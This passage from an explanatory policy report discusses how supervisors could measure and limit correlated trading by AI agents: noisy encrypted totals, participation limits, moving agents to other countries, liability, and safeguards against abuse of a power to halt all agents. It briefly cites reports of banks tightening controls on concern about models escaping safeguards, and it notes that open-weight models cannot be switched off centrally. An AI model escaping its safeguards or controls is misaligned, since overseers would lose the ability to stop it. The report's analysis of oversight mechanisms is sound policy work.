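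In Kohli's simulation, the noise added little error. With 100,000 clients at the strictest setting, the median error was 0.2 percent, and with 10 million clients it was 0.002 percent. The error is smaller in larger groups because the signal from agents acting together grows with the group, while the noise needed to hide one client does not.

The participation limit, which caps the agents' combined trading, would use a second total, measured in dollars. In these runs, the limit cut the tail loss by 41 percent, whether it used exact figures or noisy figures from 10 million clients. With only 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23 percent of days, and the tail loss fell by only 24 percent. A small country or a new market might therefore have to accept weaker privacy.

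The measurement also takes time, even without any noise. For T independent days of data, the standard error is roughly:

relative error ≈ √(2/T)

The error is about 4 percent with five years of daily data, but about 32 percent with a single month. A supervisor could use the method to see that agents had become more alike over several years, but would struggle to detect a sudden change at the start of a crisis. The dollar total is more useful at that point, because one day's figure is enough to trigger the limit.

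Kohli's analysis assumes that everyone carries out the encryption correctly, and it offers only the standard protection if platforms collude with whoever combines the figures. A platform could also send a false sum, and the encryption that protects honest firms would make it hard to trace. An official would need the power to audit platforms and make them take part. The totals also don't show which model or rule made the agents act together.

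Payment companies or online shops could use the same arithmetic to count transfers or refunds. But they would first have to agree on what to count, and industries outside finance usually have no supervisor to receive the total.

### Evasion, underinvestment and abuse

Anyone can run an openly downloadable model on their own computers, so neither its developer nor a regulator can switch off every copy. If 30 percent of the agents in a market used such models, a halt carried out by the providers of the other models would miss them. A bank or exchange can still block those agents' payments or trades. Blocking works well for actions that pass through a licensed firm, but much less well for writing software or sending messages, which agents can do through many other routes.

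Companies might also move their agents to a country with looser rules. The EU AI Act limits this by covering providers that sell models in the EU, wherever they are based, and an exchange can make foreign traders follow its rules. Mehta suggests borrowing from the Basel system, in which a committee sets international standards and each country's supervisors apply them. Setting this up would take years, and gaps in coverage would weaken the tools in the meantime. If a fifth of agents' trading moved to platforms outside Kohli's count, a limit meant to take effect at 20 percent of normal market volume would not do so until the true figure reached 25 percent.

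Some of the firms that stay will spend too little on protecting others. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50,000 a year and prevents expected losses of $20,000 to the company and $200,000 to everyone else. The safeguard is worthwhile overall, but the company would lose $30,000 by buying it. Firms do protect themselves, and Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes American banks tightening controls on their own agents. But firms have less reason to vary a selling rule to protect the wider market, since one firm's change would hardly affect a crash.

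Legal liability could make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, and the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But if a thousand firms' agents sell at the same time, a court would struggle to determine how much of the loss each firm caused. A requirement that applies to every firm avoids this problem. It might also cost little, because Kohli's three measures had no measurable cost for clients.

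The most serious objection is that a government with the power to halt all agents could use it to cripple a critic's business or a foreign competitor. An attacker who took over the halt mechanism could do the same. Even an order given in good faith can affect more people than intended. The American order of June 2026 was aimed only at foreign nationals, but it cut everyone off from Claude Fable 5.

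The American stock market's circuit breaker suggests some protections against abuse. Its thresholds are public, it treats all traders alike, and its first two halts end after 15 minutes. A halt for agents could cover only one kind of action, such as large payments, and expire within an hour unless a second body renewed it. Courts could review the decision afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues' secret thresholds would make that review harder, because outsiders could not tell whether a halt was justified. Leaving the power to halt agents with many exchanges, banks and payment networks would also make abuse harder, but they might be slow to act together in an emergency.

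Officials may also fail to use a power when they should. Mehta notes that the United States tightened its process for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023, then proposed partly reversing the change in 2026. An automatic trigger would be less vulnerable to political pressure in either direction, but most fleets of AI agents lack a signal clear enough to base a trigger on.
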